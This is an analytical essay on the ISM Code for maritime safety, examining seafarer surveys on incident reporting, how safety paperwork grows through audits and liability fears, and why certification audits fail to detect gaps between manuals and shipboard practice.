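The 2024 IMO study cites research that found similar problems elsewhere. Lappalainen and colleagues in Finland found that companies' efforts at continuous improvement were not working well because reporting had never become a habit. A study by Christensen found that companies operating vessels in Norway handled accident reports in ways that differed widely from what the rules required. Seafarers there were influenced by whether they found the safety procedures usable and whether they thought management was committed to them, so fear is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

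Neither Anderson nor Bhattacharya could calculate a rate of under-reporting, because neither had an independent count of incidents to compare with the reports. Bhattacharya's evidence that crews withheld reports is strong for his four ships because people explained in detail what they left out and why. For the rest of the industry, the evidence shows only that many seafarers have motives to do the same.

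### What the 2024 percentages mean

In the 2024 study, the panel analysed comments from 273 seafarers. Of these, 125 (45.8 percent) described problems with the SMS or with how their ships applied the Code, and about 75 (27.5 percent) complained of too much paperwork.

The 45.8 percent who described problems with their SMS are a share of the people who answered the panel's question, not of all seafarers. The question asked for "any specific areas of the ISM Code that you believe require improvement or revision", so a seafarer who was content with the Code had nothing to write. More than 1,200 of the 1,501 people surveyed gave no answer, and nobody knows how many of them were satisfied and how many were in a hurry. Of everyone surveyed, 8 percent described problems with the SMS and 5 percent complained of paperwork. These figures are minimums, because some people who skipped the question must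 have had complaints too.

In their comments, officers described overlong checklists and having to enter the same information in several documents. Some said their procedures did not match the work on their ship, and others said theirs were so vague that people could read them in different ways. One complained of a 29-page form for familiarising new crew members with the ship. Several thought forms made ships less safe by adding to the crew's workload and fatigue.

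The panel's interviews are better evidence that the paperwork is a real burden. All the groups it interviewed said the SMS had increased paperwork, and most said it had encouraged people to manage safety by ticking boxes. Tired officers might exaggerate the burden, but the organizations that write and certify the systems have less reason to. They also told the panel that procedures often didn't match the work crews did. This points more directly to paperwork compliance than complaints about volume do, because a crew can follow a long procedure but can't honestly sign one that misdescribes how they work.

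### People who credit the Code

Only nine of the 273 respondents wrote that the Code had done good, but they volunteered this when asked for problems.

The interviews were more balanced, because they opened with a question about both benefits and problems. Most groups said that the Code had raised safety standards and improved companies' understanding of safety culture, and some mentioned better communication between ship and shore. Most interviewees said that it had made the company responsible for what happened on its ships. A company representative recalled that people ashore had not taken much accountability for events on board before the Code, but complained that many people now saw it as a paperwork exercise. These opinions are compatible, because the Code can force an office to take responsibility for its ships, and the office can then meet that responsibility through paperwork.

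A master who answered Anderson's survey wrote that if the crew used the system properly, it put the pressure back on the office, which had to be seen to put things right. A written non-conformity about a broken pump stays in the file until someone deals with it, whereas a telephone call leaves little trace. This helps only a crew that dares to write the report, and blame and contracts affect whether it does.

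Anderson also reports a survey by the Swedish Club, a marine insurer, of its members. Of the 94 companies that replied, 68 percent said their ships' incident rates had improved since they introduced the Code, and none said they had got worse. Nearly all of those who saw an improvement gave the Code at least some of the credit. Companies have an interest in telling their insurer that they are getting safer, so the 68 percent deserves some scepticism. The companies also named excessive paperwork as the main reason why a safety system fails, but they put checklists and procedures for key operations among the three most important reasons why one succeeds.

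In Finland, too, most of the seafarers, companies and others whom Lappalainen and colleagues studied emphasized the Code's benefits, according to the IMO study. They reported better cooperation between ship and shore and more awareness of safety, but they also said that their companies had made the SMS too complicated and that the documents did not match practice on board.

### Why the answers differ

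Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from how the questions were worded. Many seafarers could have given both the favourable answers in IMO's 2005 survey and the complaints in the 2024 one. Anderson's questionnaire shows this most clearly, because the same people approved of their company's culture in one answer and gave reasons for not reporting to it in another. Staff at an AI developer would probably also say yes if a reviewer asked whether they felt free to raise concerns, so the reviewer would learn more by asking when they last decided not to raise one.

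Anderson's respondents differed by nationality more than he had expected. About 60 percent of those from the mostly rich OECD countries saw no real fall in incidents since the Code. More than 60 percent of those from the Indian subcontinent and the Far East, mainly Indians and Filipinos, saw a significant fall. The OECD replies arrived first, so if Anderson had stopped counting early, he would have reported a workforce much more hostile to the Code.

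Anderson considered whether the Indian and Filipino seafarers had given the answers they thought he wanted. Indian friends in the industry told him this might have happened a little, but that most of the answers were sincere. Age may also have affected the answers. Some of the most negative replies seemed to come from people who had been at sea for many years or had retired, and it was often unclear whether they had ever sailed under the Code. Anderson had not asked respondents their ages, so he could not check.

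On Bhattacharya's ships, nationality made no such difference. Seafarers from eastern Europe, the Far East and OECD countries all dismissed the SMS. Perhaps they were franker with a researcher who had spent weeks on board than they would have been on a form. But Bhattacharya asked whether the SMS kept them safe, while Anderson asked whether incidents had fallen. A seafarer might well believe that incidents had fallen for reasons other than the SMS.

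Some evidence suggests that secure employment helps the Code work. Bhattacharya cites a review in which 44 of 48 studies linked insecure jobs to poor communication between workers and managers, and a survey of 627 seafarers on car carriers, 96 percent of whom had fixed short-term contracts. Anderson found continuity of employment in every company where the Code was working well. Bhattacharya had no company with permanently employed crews for comparison. The officers he studied also feared for their jobs even though the industry was slightly short of officers at the time, so their fear did not depend only on how easily a company could replace them.

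Secure work may not be enough, either. The IMO study describes research by Vandeskog, who did fieldwork on eight ships over two and a half years. Most of the seafarers had a negative view of the SMS, and many felt it was an imposition. They were Norwegian, and Norwegian seafarers generally have more secure jobs than crews hired through agencies abroad. A longer contract also would not have given more time to the overloaded navigators whom Størkersen and colleagues interviewed.

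Short contracts can also cause problems even when crews aren't afraid to report incidents. A port inspection official told the IMO panel that agency crews stay for four to eight months and cannot absorb even an excellent safety management system in that time. If lack of time is the main problem, a promise not to punish people who report incidents will help little, and a shorter manual might help more.

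Differences between companies probably matter most. Anderson describes one company that ran ten chemical tankers from northern Europe with all-Filipino crews. Before 1998 it had more accidents and claims than average, and it calculated its avoidable losses at about $2.5 million a year. It improved its seafarers' terms of employment and kept them on the same ships where it could. It sent draft procedures to the ships for comment, trained masters and chief engineers as auditors, and publicly thanked anyone who reported a near miss. It aimed to cut its losses by $750,000 in the first year and cut them by $1 million. Accidents and claims later fell almost to zero, and nearly all the crew stayed with the company.

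This is the most impressive success in the testimony, but Anderson kept the company anonymous, so nobody else can check the figures. The company also changed so much at once that we can't tell whether better contracts, better training or better procedures caused the improvement. The ratings on Bhattacharya's ships kept quiet about their concerns, but this case at least shows that Filipino crews may speak up about incidents if the company gives them good reason to.

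A ferry operator in the same survey also let its crews help write the SMS. In nearly three years they submitted more than 400 requests to change it, and the designated person judged over 95 percent of them valid and sensible. He did not claim that everyone had accepted the system. He sometimes commanded one of the ships himself, and the masters and chief engineers told him they found it easier to report a problem to someone who had done the job.

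## How safety paperwork grows

The ISM Code takes up no more than six pages as an appendix to *Bureaucracy overload calling for audit implosion* (Størkersen, 2018). Yet a chief officer on a Norwegian bulk vessel recalled that when his crew got their first safety management system, they had to throw away their own simple sheets and take on 23 binders.

In *How deregulation can become overregulation*, Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues investigated why companies write so many rules when governments require so few, using interviews from 2017 with that officer and 44 other people. Ten were navigators from six coastal shipping companies. The other 35 worked for seven salmon-farming companies, which are outside the ISM Code but have had to keep similar systems under Norwegian law since 1996. Fish farming is very profitable and coastal shipping has thin margins, so an explanation that fits both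 cannot depend on how profitable a company is.

For the article, Størkersen and her co-authors used only what people said about excessive rules, and they acknowledge that leaving out the good experiences skews the material. The interviews can therefore show how paperwork grows, but not how common excessive paperwork is. The shipping interviews also include no owners, only navigators describing what owners do. Størkersen's 2018 thesis partly fills that gap, because she and her co-workers interviewed 83 people for it, including regulators and company managers. But the thesis and the article are not independent, since they share a lead author and both cover coastal cargo ships.

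The article identifies three mechanisms: companies document work so that someone can audit it, managers protect themselves against liability, and auditors' practices favour standard documents.

### Making work auditable

Much of the work on a coastal ship depends on judgement. A captain who has berthed at the same quay hundreds of times adjusts to the wind and current without writing anything down. An auditor who comes aboard for a day will see little of this, so the company documents this work in a form the auditor can examine later, usually a procedure and a signed record.

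The records also have to look alike, or the office cannot compare one ship or fish farm with another. Fish farm workers used to adapt their work to conditions at their own site. Central managers then standardized the routines, and one operational manager told the researchers that standardization was the purpose of a procedure. But a single procedure for all sites has to mention equipment and situations that most sites don't have.

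Many coastal shipping companies buy ready-made systems from consultants. The navigators said the consultants had written these systems for vessels with more complicated work. One chief officer, whose vessel carried fish feed, said the crew got the procedures of a large offshore vessel but not its operations or training. Owners leave crews to adapt the text, but crews receive new systems quite often and don't have time to rewrite each one, so they carry on working as before.

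Another chief officer did rewrite the procedures to match what his crew actually did. He thought the Code contributed to safety, and that colleagues who disagreed often didn't know enough about it. If he was right, some of the excess paperwork exists because companies and crews misunderstand what they are free to change. Guidance from flag states may not make this much clearer. The Cayman Islands Shipping Registry (2026) describes the Code's aim as a system that is "comprehensive and accountable" and specific to the company's operation. A company can make a manual look comprehensive by adding pages, but it needs someone who knows the ship to make it specific.

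### Protection against blame

Managers worry that after an accident somebody will ask why they had no procedure for the job. An operational manager at a fish farm said they needed a procedure for every task, because if something went wrong without one, "one gets hung". Companies therefore write down things that everyone knows. One worker gave the example of a rule that only a driver with certified training may drive a vehicle that requires a certificate.

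A manager in charge of one company's procedures said that few people had read them and that he or she had never expected many to. A procedure that nobody reads can't guide the work, but the company can still show it after an accident. The interviewees said that managers, insurers and lawyers also treat the offshore petroleum industry's very extensive systems as the standard to copy, although they suit neither a fish farm nor a small cargo ship.

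Long manuals also move responsibility down to the crew. A chief officer on a bulk vessel said that following every procedure was often close to impossible, but that an officer who broke one would be held responsible if something went wrong. He described the arrangement as an extreme exercise in disclaiming liability.

This may do little to protect the company. If crews cannot follow a rule, an investigator can use it as written evidence that the company failed to enforce its own system. Størkersen and colleagues did not examine whether long manuals had helped anyone in court or in an insurance dispute. Their evidence concerns only people's belief that manuals protect them, but that belief is enough to make manuals longer.

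Some of the paperwork arose only from uncertainty about what "documentation" meant. A chief officer on a live fish carrier had thrown out many binders that were on board only because the company required the notes of every safety meeting to be kept in a binder on a shelf.

### What auditors reward

A shipping company cannot trade without its certificates. Coastal companies have little money to spare, so they look for the cheapest system likely to pass an audit. A standard format helps because the auditor will recognize it. One chief officer said that an owner could easily get zero non-conformities this way and never adapt the system to the ship, which he compared to bringing apples to school to please the teacher and going hungry.

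The Code also sets no maximum length for a safety manual. An auditor can record a non-conformity for a missing procedure, but has no obvious requirement to cite against an unnecessary one. Størkersen found that Norwegian regulators, who once inspected the quality of what companies did, now mostly audit whether a system exists and whether people use it. They do not control its content. This leaves nobody outside the company to say that a manual is too long.

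Auditors also focus on different hazards. A fish farm manager described one auditor who had been through an accident with chlorine and acids and concentrated on those, while others might walk past a crane in terrible condition. A company that wants to satisfy every auditor will tend to add procedures for each one's speciality. Fish farms face audits by the government, insurers and private certification bodies, and the private ones add their own requirements.

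These audits had some value. An operational manager said that frequent private audits made his staff practise small things they would otherwise overlook. At first the auditors gave them perhaps a hundred items to improve, and later hardly any. The number may have fallen because the farm became safer or because its staff learned how to pass.

### From one finding to a new form

One chief officer's complaint shows how an audit can start the process. A procedure on his ship required the crew to plan their voyages. They did, but the voyages were all the same and they did not plan each one, so an auditor recorded a non-conformity. The owner was unhappy, the finding affected the ship's certification, and the company had to correct the problem before it could close the case.

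The company could have rewritten the procedure so that the crew used one standard plan and noted only what had changed, such as the weather or a new obstruction. Somebody would have had to argue for that, and the next auditor might have disagreed. The company could instead have introduced a planning form for every voyage. The officer did not say which it chose, but Størkersen and colleagues report that companies commonly close a case by adding a procedure, which is fairly cheap and gets the system through the next audit.

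Suppose this owner added the form. The next auditor asks to see the forms, finds one for each voyage and is satisfied. The crew now copy out the same plan several times a week. Because the form is now a requirement, a later auditor can record another non-conformity if they miss one. The company might then add a monthly check that all the forms are complete.

Incidents, like audit findings, lead companies to add paperwork. A company representative told the panel behind the 2024 IMO study that after a near miss, people ask managers ashore, "What have you added to the checklist?" People who ask this assume that something was missing, and a manager can answer them within a day. Hiring another deckhand or replacing a winch takes money and time, and persuading a crew to work differently may leave nothing to put in the file. Sometimes a new procedure is the right response, and 17 percent of the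 accident reports that the panel analysed identified a lack of written procedures.

No event prompts anyone to remove a form, and building sites have the same imbalance. For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced safety practitioners and observed work at 11 sites. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a report from the Australian health and safety institute AIHS, summarizes what they found about how clutter grows. Requirements were easy to add after an incident and hard to remove, and companies often turned their response to one serious event into a blanket rule that then applied to work without the same risk. People kept old rules out of habit. A safety coordinator said of one generic policy that "it does not match what we actually do now".

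A manager who removes a check just before an accident will have to explain why, but nobody has to account for the hours that crews spend on a useless check. AI developers may find it even harder to remove checks, because outsiders can compare the published versions of a safety framework and cannot easily tell whether a developer has dropped a pointless formality or weakened a promise.

Shipping companies may not know what their manuals contain. Splash247's *Are you fluent in Quality Management-ese?*, an article in the shipping press, describes a spoof text that went unnoticed in a ferry company's system. The company did not track amendments at the time, so crew members returning from leave had to reread the whole book to find out what had changed. This is only one anecdote, but a company in that position would struggle to find the forms it no longer needs.

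### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A checklist starts with 40 items. Each year, incidents and audits add 12 and somebody removes 1, so the list grows by 11 a year:

40 + (10 × 11) = 150 items after ten years

At a minute per item, the time needed rises from 40 minutes to 150. If the officer still has only 40 minutes, each item gets 16 seconds. Each addition takes only a minute, and the person who proposed it could reasonably have said that avoiding an accident was worth a minute.

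Removing a fixed share of the list each year eventually stops its growth, while removing a fixed number of items stops it only if the company removes at least as many as it adds. If the company dropped 10 percent of the list every year and still added 12 items, the list would level off at 120, where 10 percent is also 12. To stay at 40 items, the company would have to drop 30 percent every year. Few safety managers would delete that many checks, so a company that wants short checklists has to add items much more slowly.

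### How large the systems are

Measurements of the size of safety management systems (SMS) are scarce. One source is Li (2024), *Assessing the burden of an excessive SMS size*, a master's thesis from World Maritime University's programme in Dalian. According to the IMO study, which calls the author Xian, the thesis measured the size of the systems used on ships and found that the number of forms and checklists seafarers had to complete each day affected their workload and the ship's operational efficiency. The IMO study gives no page or form counts, so its summary does not show how big a typical system is or at what size problems begin.

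The other figures, such as the 23 binders and the 29-page familiarization form, are single cases. People remember and repeat extreme cases, so these are poor guides to the average. They also don't measure growth. To measure it, a researcher would need successive editions of the same ships' manuals, which companies rarely publish.

Growth isn't inevitable, either. The ship with 23 binders later shrank its system. A recognized organization told the IMO panel that many companies still used systems designed in the late twentieth century for the requirements of that time. Nobody had cleared those systems out. They may have kept growing, but some may just have gone out of date.

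### The audit society

In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power offered a broader explanation, an "audit explosion" in which governments and companies increasingly used audits to show that they were accountable. In what he called the audit society, organizations must make their activities measurable so that outsiders can check them, at the expense of trust, dialogue and people's freedom to use their own judgement.

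Størkersen and colleagues apply this idea to ships and fish farms, and use the word "auditism" to describe people going to great lengths just to be auditable. A crew does a task because an auditor will look for it, and the auditor looks for it because it is in the manual. The manual, the crew's work and the audit can then all match while a hazard develops somewhere the manual does not mention.

One of their examples is that seafarers who used to dislike internal audits had begun to welcome them as preparation for the official ones. The article reports no evidence that anybody thought these audits made the company safer. But the chief officer it quotes said that an internal auditor had noticed everything he and a colleague "had become blind to", so he seems to have learned something about his ship as well as about passing the next audit.

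The theory fits the two industries well, since both developed long manuals despite different regulators and very different profits. It is less useful for explaining why companies within an industry differ. One fish farming company, for example, had a simple system that its employees liked. Størkersen concludes in her thesis that companies cannot turn simple, goal-based rules like the ISM Code into simple safety management, and calls for an "audit implosion", meaning much less emphasis on whether work can be audited. That conclusion is too strong if even one company has managed it. Audits probably make long manuals more likely, but managers still have some choice. Fear of liability could also lead companies to write long manuals, even without audits.

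San Cristóbal, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *How should a ship's Operational Management System be designed?* that the Code may lead to systems centred on documents and detached from the ship. Their paper is a literature review that cites Størkersen's research on this point, so it adds little independent support.

Going back to detailed government rules might not reduce the paperwork. Størkersen and colleagues suggest that companies may end up with at least as many rules when they write their own as when governments write them. This is a criticism of goal-based regulation, but it gives little support to detailed government rules. One company representative warned the IMO panel against adding prescriptive rules to the Code. The representative thought that letting companies write their own procedures had given them a sense of ownership and produced clear procedures and checklists.

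### When checklists help

Checklists can prevent errors, which is a strong reason not to treat all of this paperwork as waste. Airline pilots use short checklists before take-off because even experienced people forget steps when they are tired or interrupted. A ship's officer preparing to send someone into a tank can forget steps for the same reasons.

Seafarers don't reject paperwork as such. Gardner (2021), in *When sea safety becomes unsafe*, reports a small survey that she, a shipmaster, carried out for an undergraduate dissertation:

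| Procedure or document | Seafarers who found it useful |
|---|---|
| Ship familiarization | 94.6% |
| Assessing risks together with the crew who will do the work | 87.5% |
| Written procedures for routine tasks | 83.9% |
| Assessing risks informally | 82.1% |
| Investigating incidents on the ship itself | 78.6% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 56 people, so the differences between the rows mean little. But support is high in every row, and highest for familiarization, the subject of that 29-page form. Seafarers evidently want to be shown round a new ship. They objected to unrealistic procedures, duplication, and maintenance plans written for a different ship.

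Raheemy and colleagues make a distinction that accounts for this. Some safety work has little value however well a company does it, because it rests on a false assumption. AIHS gives the example of using the overall rate of recorded injuries to judge the risk of serious ones. Other work is useful in principle but becomes clutter because it is badly designed or delivered, or because people can't get at it or don't use it properly. Most of the forms that seafarers complain about seem to be of this second kind, and companies should redesign them rather than abolish them. Raheemy and colleagues also caution that researchers need more evidence to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries.

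Entry into an enclosed space shows why the length and timing of a checklist matter. Before anyone climbs in, an officer could read six questions from a card at the hatch, including whether the air reading is safe and whether someone is standing by. The car​d is short enough to finish without skipping anything, and the officer stops the job if any answer is no. If the same questions are instead on the fourth page of a permit, among items about equipment the ship doesn't carry, and the officer fills it in at the office that evening, the answers come too late to stop anyone from entering the tank. An auditor might still prefer the permit because it has more signatures.

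A memory aid has to be short, while a record made for an auditor needs names, times and reference numbers. When one document serves both purposes, every addition to the record makes the memory aid harder to use. Crews also need a way to correct the text, like the one the engineers in Bhattacharya's study had for their own manual.

Gardner also describes a company whose safety manager noticed during a refit that the safety officer was spending too much time at a computer. The manager cut the officer's paperwork to allow more time with the workers, and reported measurable improvements in safety, though Gardner gives no figures. The company made the change permanent. It did not abolish all of the paperwork, some of which the manager thought an office should do.

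## Why certification audits miss the gap

The International Association of Classification Societies warns auditors in its common rules, *Procedural Requirements for ISM Code Certification* (2020), that an audit is a sampling process. Nobody should therefore assume that a ship has no non-conformities because the auditor reported none. A ship that passes gets the same certificate whether the auditor searched hard or barely looked, so someone who sees only the certificate can't tell how thorough the audit was.

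What an auditor misses depends largely on ordinary arrangements, such as who picks the audit date and what counts as proof that the company has fixed a problem. *Instructions for the guidance of surveyors on International management code* (2024), from the United Kingdom's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), describes these arrangements in detail. The MCA mostly audits British ships itself instead of appointing ROs. Some people told the panel behind the 2024 IMO study that flag states that audit their own ships keep better control, so British practice is unlikely to be the worst.

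### Who pays the auditor

A shipping company pays for its own audit. The fee usually goes to an RO that may also survey the ship's hull and machinery for the same owner, so an auditor who fails the ship risks upsetting a regular client. Nearly all the groups the IMO panel interviewed agreed that ROs risked a conflict of interest, although a few said they had not experienced one.

One company representative said flag states and ROs "don't want to raise findings against us", partly because they expected a dissatisfied company to move to a more lenient flag. This complaint deserves some weight because it came from a customer, who had no obvious reason to want stricter audits. A port inspection official said that the RO has often assessed the SMS when it was new, so an auditor who later calls it inadequate is also criticizing a colleague's approval. IACS requires the people who advise a company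 on its SMS to be entirely independent of those who certify it, but this does not stop a classification society from defending its own earlier certificate.

A company's freedom to choose its auditor may matter more than the fact that it pays for the audit. The MCA also charges the company it audits, at an hourly rate and in advance. But a company that dislikes an MCA auditor cannot simply hire another firm, and would usually have to move its ships to another flag.

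All of this is testimony, and some of it is too sweeping. A flag state official told the panel, "I have yet to see an RO raising a major", meaning a major non-conformity, but the ROs' own data include some, so that official's experience was not universal. Testing whether fees make audits more lenient would require comparing how the same RO treats large and small clients with similar ships.

### Choosing the date

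The company asks for the audit. For the check midway through the SMC's five years, it can choose any date between the second and third anniversaries, so it has a year to pick a convenient port and an experienced master. The auditor then plans the audit with the company. British auditors send the plan ahead, preferably by a few days. It covers the areas they will visit, the people they will interview and the documents they will review.

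Auditors have good reasons to give notice, since ships move, auditors have to travel to them, and crews need rest. But notice also gives the crew time to prepare, which affects what the auditor can learn. Repairing a fire door makes the ship safer, though the auditor won't discover that the door had been broken for months. The crew might also fill in six months of missing records for drills that never took place, which makes the ship no safer and hides the missed drills from the auditor.

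We lack good figures on last-minute preparation for audits. Herdzik (2026), in *Remarks on the Evaluation of the Correct Implementation of the ISM Code*, writes that companies stage activity for audits, including fictitious training and messages sent only to show that information is flowing. He calls this fairly common and hard to detect. Herdzik teaches marine engineering in Poland and draws on his own observations and conversations with ships' engineers, so this is an informed impression, not a measurement. He also describes pressure on heads of department to report maintenance inspections as complete when the office knows nobody has done them. Both claims fit what Bhattacharya saw on the four tankers he studied, where officers filled in forms late or falsely when no audit was imminent.

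### A day alongside

The MCA expects one auditor to spend 6 to 10 hours on a cargo ship's midway audit and 6 to 12 hours on its renewal audit. A passenger ship takes at least 16 hours. IACS requires each scheduled audit to cover every element of the Code, which sets out its requirements for companies and ships in 12 sections. An eight-hour audit therefore allows an average of 40 minutes per section, and less once the auditor has held the opening and closing meetings, walked round the deck and engine room, and watched a drill.

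Many of the panel's interviewees said that ROs rushed these visits. Some ROs combined the safety audit with other inspections, such as those for seafarers' working conditions, which left less attention for the SMS. The MCA tells its auditors not to rush an audit to fit the ship's cargo schedule. If time runs out, the company has to arrange and pay for another visit. An RO that did the same would be charging a client who could switch to another RO.

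Audits are shortest when a ship has just changed flag or manager, which may be when it needs the most attention. The ship can trade for six months on an interim certificate, and the MCA allows only 4 to 6 hours for the interim audit of a cargo ship. DG Shipping, India's shipping directorate, complained in *Engineering Circular No. 128* that auditors were not verifying the SMS thoroughly at this stage and that this was exposing ships to serious accidents. It ordered auditors to comment explicitly on what the log books showed about the ship's previous year.

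Auditors also usually visit ships in port. Batalden and Sydnes (2015) interviewed 18 people in the industry about auditing. According to the IMO study, they found that auditors who visited in port had little chance to see how the crew carried out operations. Auditors assessed compliance mainly by inspecting documents, and some lacked the operational knowledge to judge the safety management system. Some companies responded by adjusting their systems to suit the audit.

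IACS tells auditors to observe operations, interview the crew and examine equipment as well as read records. The MCA lists 22 shipboard activities that an auditor might watch, including mooring, anchoring, navigation with a pilot and keeping watch at sea. An auditor who boards and leaves at the same berth can't see most of the work done while the ship is under way. Entry into an enclosed space is not on the list. Auditors can add it, but they could hardly ask the crew to enter a dangerous tank for an audit.

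A drill is the nearest substitute for watching an emergency. The MCA wants its auditors to see one on every cargo ship, as far as practicable, but IACS asks for one only "as appropriate". An RO told the panel that many flag states do not require a drill either, and that even a witnessed drill might reveal little because the audit was so short. The MCA tells the company about the drill beforehand, so the crew can rehearse. Still, if a crew cannot start the lifeboat engine after several days' warning, it could not do so without warning, and an auditor would not learn this from the ship's files.

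A remote auditor can interview people and read files, but sees only the parts of the ship that somebody on board chooses to show. ROs adopted remote audits widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, and most of the groups the panel interviewed opposed continuing them. One flag state official described an owner who wanted a remote audit because the ship was hard to reach and the classification society had no surveyor nearby. The official agreed but suggested a follow-up visit, and the society objected that it was auditing everyone remotely. The panel recommended that IMO allow remote ship audits only in exceptional circumstances.

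### What a sample can reveal

Auditors can check only some of the records, but this matters less than it might seem. Suppose that a ship has 250 tank-entry permits on file and the auditor reads ten of them. If one permit in ten has a visible fault, such as a missing signature, the auditor has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the faulty permits are instead complete but false, the auditor will probably find none of them, and reading all 250 would hardly help. The air meter's stored readings, or a log showing where the officer was at the time, might expose them. IACS allows auditors to check whether records are authentic and to ask other certifying bodies for information, but these checks take time.

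Interviews could also reveal false permits. The MCA tells auditors to interview a random sample of people on board, which is better than letting the master choose. But a rating who is worried about his next contract has little reason to be frank with an auditor who will leave that evening, especially if someone from the company is listening. This may happen, since IACS makes the company responsible for appointing staff to accompany the auditor.

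The audit data suggest that auditors using these methods rarely detect some problems. Seafarers and companies complained to the panel that masters lacked real authority and that designated persons ashore were overloaded or too close to management. Yet the master's authority accounted for only 2.3 percent of the non-conformities that ROs found on ships, and the designated person for 0.2 percent. An auditor can easily check that a manual gives the master overriding authority, but it is much harder to find out whether a master who delayed sailing in bad weather would keep his job.

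Auditors in other industries may have similar trouble. In a paper on audits of industrial companies' emergency response, Bjelle and Sydnes cite research from several sectors that casts doubt on whether audits find evidence of actual safety practice.

### Closing a finding

Even an auditor who finds a problem may never learn whether the company solved it. Suppose an auditor discovers that the crew entered a ballast tank without a permit. Under the IACS rules, the company must submit a plan that identifies the cause and prevents a recurrence, and carry it out within three months of the audit. But the auditor can renew the certificate as soon as the two sides agree on a schedule.

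In June the company might send a revised procedure and a training sheet that every crew member has signed. The designated person tells the auditor in writing that the work is done, with objective evidence "where possible", and the auditor closes the finding if satisfied. The MCA does not normally send anyone back to the ship. IACS requires someone to verify, by the next scheduled audit, that the correction worked. That audit could be two or three years later, when many of those who signed the training sheet will have left.

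Some groups told the IMO panel that ROs closed findings on poor or limited evidence. The panel also cites studies in which companies used "quick fixes" to close findings. A signed training sheet shows that somebody raised the subject with the crew, but not that the crew changed what they do, which is what the original finding was about.

Under the British rules, a finding cannot stay open for more than three months. If the company needs longer to fix the problem, the auditor closes the finding and raises another. The records then show a closed finding and a new one, although the ship has had the same problem throughout. Judging the system by how promptly it closes findings would therefore overstate how quickly problems are fixed.

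Major non-conformities get much stricter treatment. The ship cannot sail until the crew or company has removed the serious threat and the auditor has downgraded the finding. An additional audit should follow within about three months. IACS members must also report major findings to the flag state, but they have no general duty to report ordinary ones, and audit reports are confidential. One group told the panel that flag states were not hearing about problems that ROs had identified. If the same weak procedure turned up on ships with different ROs, the flag state might not notice the pattern.

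### Nine percent or fifty

The ROs' own records are the best evidence that auditors differ. For five ROs and one flag state, the panel could calculate the share of audits between 2019 and 2023 that found at least one ISM non-conformity. The share was about 9 percent for one RO, about 45 to 50 percent for another, and roughly 20 to 30 percent for the other three ROs and the flag state.

All these ROs belong to IACS and follow the same audit rules. Differences between fleets surely explain some of the fivefold gap, and the RO with the lowest rate may have had better clients with newer ships. The ROs may also have recorded the same problems differently. An auditor can write up a weakness as an "observation", which the company is not obliged to correct, and the panel left observations out of its count. Two auditors could therefore find the same weakness, but only one of them record it in a way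 that the panel counted.

Within each organization, the rates for company offices and for ships were similar. This could mean that each RO has its own habits about what to write down, whether it is auditing an office or a ship. But badly run companies probably also have badly run ships, which would produce the same pattern. The panel's interviews favour the first explanation, since most of the groups had noticed inconsistencies between auditors, and some blamed poor training. Separating the two explanations would require auditors from different ROs to visit the same ships without seeing each other's results.

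Without such a test, a low rate of findings could mean either that the ships are good or that the auditors are lenient, and the certificates look the same in both cases.

### Could auditors have seen the accidents coming?

For each of the 65 accident reports, the panel's two analysts considered whether an earlier inspection could have identified the safety management failure. They answered yes for 37 accidents and probably or maybe for another 13. The panel took these 50 accidents, 77 percent of the total, as evidence that audits had missed failures they could have found.

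Hindsight probably inflates this figure. An auditor who visits a ship a year before a fire sees dozens of minor weaknesses and doesn't know which of them will matter. The question also set a lower bar by asking whether anyone could ever have identified a problem, rather than whether a competent auditor with eight hours to cover twelve sections would have. In a fairer test, analysts would get the files of many ships as they stood before any accident and try to pick out the dangerous ones.

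The 65 reports cover only ships on which something went wrong, so they cannot show how often audits succeed, and the 77 percent is not the share of failures that auditors miss. If an auditor found a broken fire pump and the company repaired it, a fire that the pump later kept from spreading would not be among the reports.

The reports are more useful for identifying what kind of failure auditors would have had to notice:

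| Failure in safety management | Reports (of 65) |
|---|---|
| SMS not fully implemented | 31 |
| SMS incomplete, or not followed by the organization as a whole | 30 |
| Individuals did not follow procedures | 26 |
| No risk assessment before the job | 15 |
| No written procedure | 11 |
| No analysis of the task's risks in the SMS | 7 |
| No common language | 4 |

A report can appear in several rows, so the rows add up to 124. The share of accidents that involved an incomplete or neglected system may be much lower than the 94 percent (61 of 65) obtained by adding the top two rows, because a ship with an incomplete SMS may well have failed to implement the rest of it too. The panel recorded an incomplete SMS in 20 reports, or 31 percent.

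A missing procedure should be the easiest failure to find from documents, provided that the auditor knows which jobs the crew do. Yet the panel found missing procedures in only 11 reports. Far more of the failures concerned what people did with the procedures they had. Some were settled habits, such as the panel's example of a ship whose SMS requires a lookout on the bridge at all times, but where everyone, including the managers ashore, accepts that there isn't one. An auditor might discover this by asking several crew members who was on lookout the previous night. But if an officer skips a step just once, six months after an audit, even a perfect audit could not have found that failure.

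### What auditors find and what causes accidents

Batalden and Sydnes had also studied accidents before they turned to auditing. Batalden and Sydnes (2013), in *Maritime safety and the ISM code*, took 85 reports by British investigators, published between July 2002 and July 2010, and treated each ship as a separate case, which gave 94 cases. They identified 478 causal factors and assigned each to a section of the Code. The ROs' data for the IMO study use the same sections, so it is possible to put the two side by side:

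| Section of the Code | Share of ROs' non-conformities on ships, 2019–2023 | Share of causal factors in accidents, 2002–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Shipboard operations | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Resources and personnel | 10.8% | 28.0% |
| Emergency preparedness | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Master's responsibility and authority | 2.3% | 14.4% |

Auditors mostly found problems with maintenance, while accident investigators mostly found problems with people. An auditor at the berth can see a corroded valve or an overdue service in the maintenance log, but the crew's skill is harder to see. Batalden and Sydnes report that the crew members in their cases all met the formal qualification requirements but lacked the knowledge and skills to operate the ship or its equipment safely. One investigation concluded that a master had shown a fundamental misunderstanding of how to anchor, but he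 held the right certificate, so an auditor checking his papers would have found no problem.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The columns cover different ships in different decades. Batalden and Sydnes chose the British reports because British investigators look for human factors, which raises the share of causes that involve people. They also classified the causes themselves, although one checked the other's choices. And maintenance may cause few accidents partly because auditors and surveyors pay so much attention to it. If so, the low figure in the right-hand column is partly due to the audits' success. But that wouldn't explain why auditors recorded so little about masters and crews.

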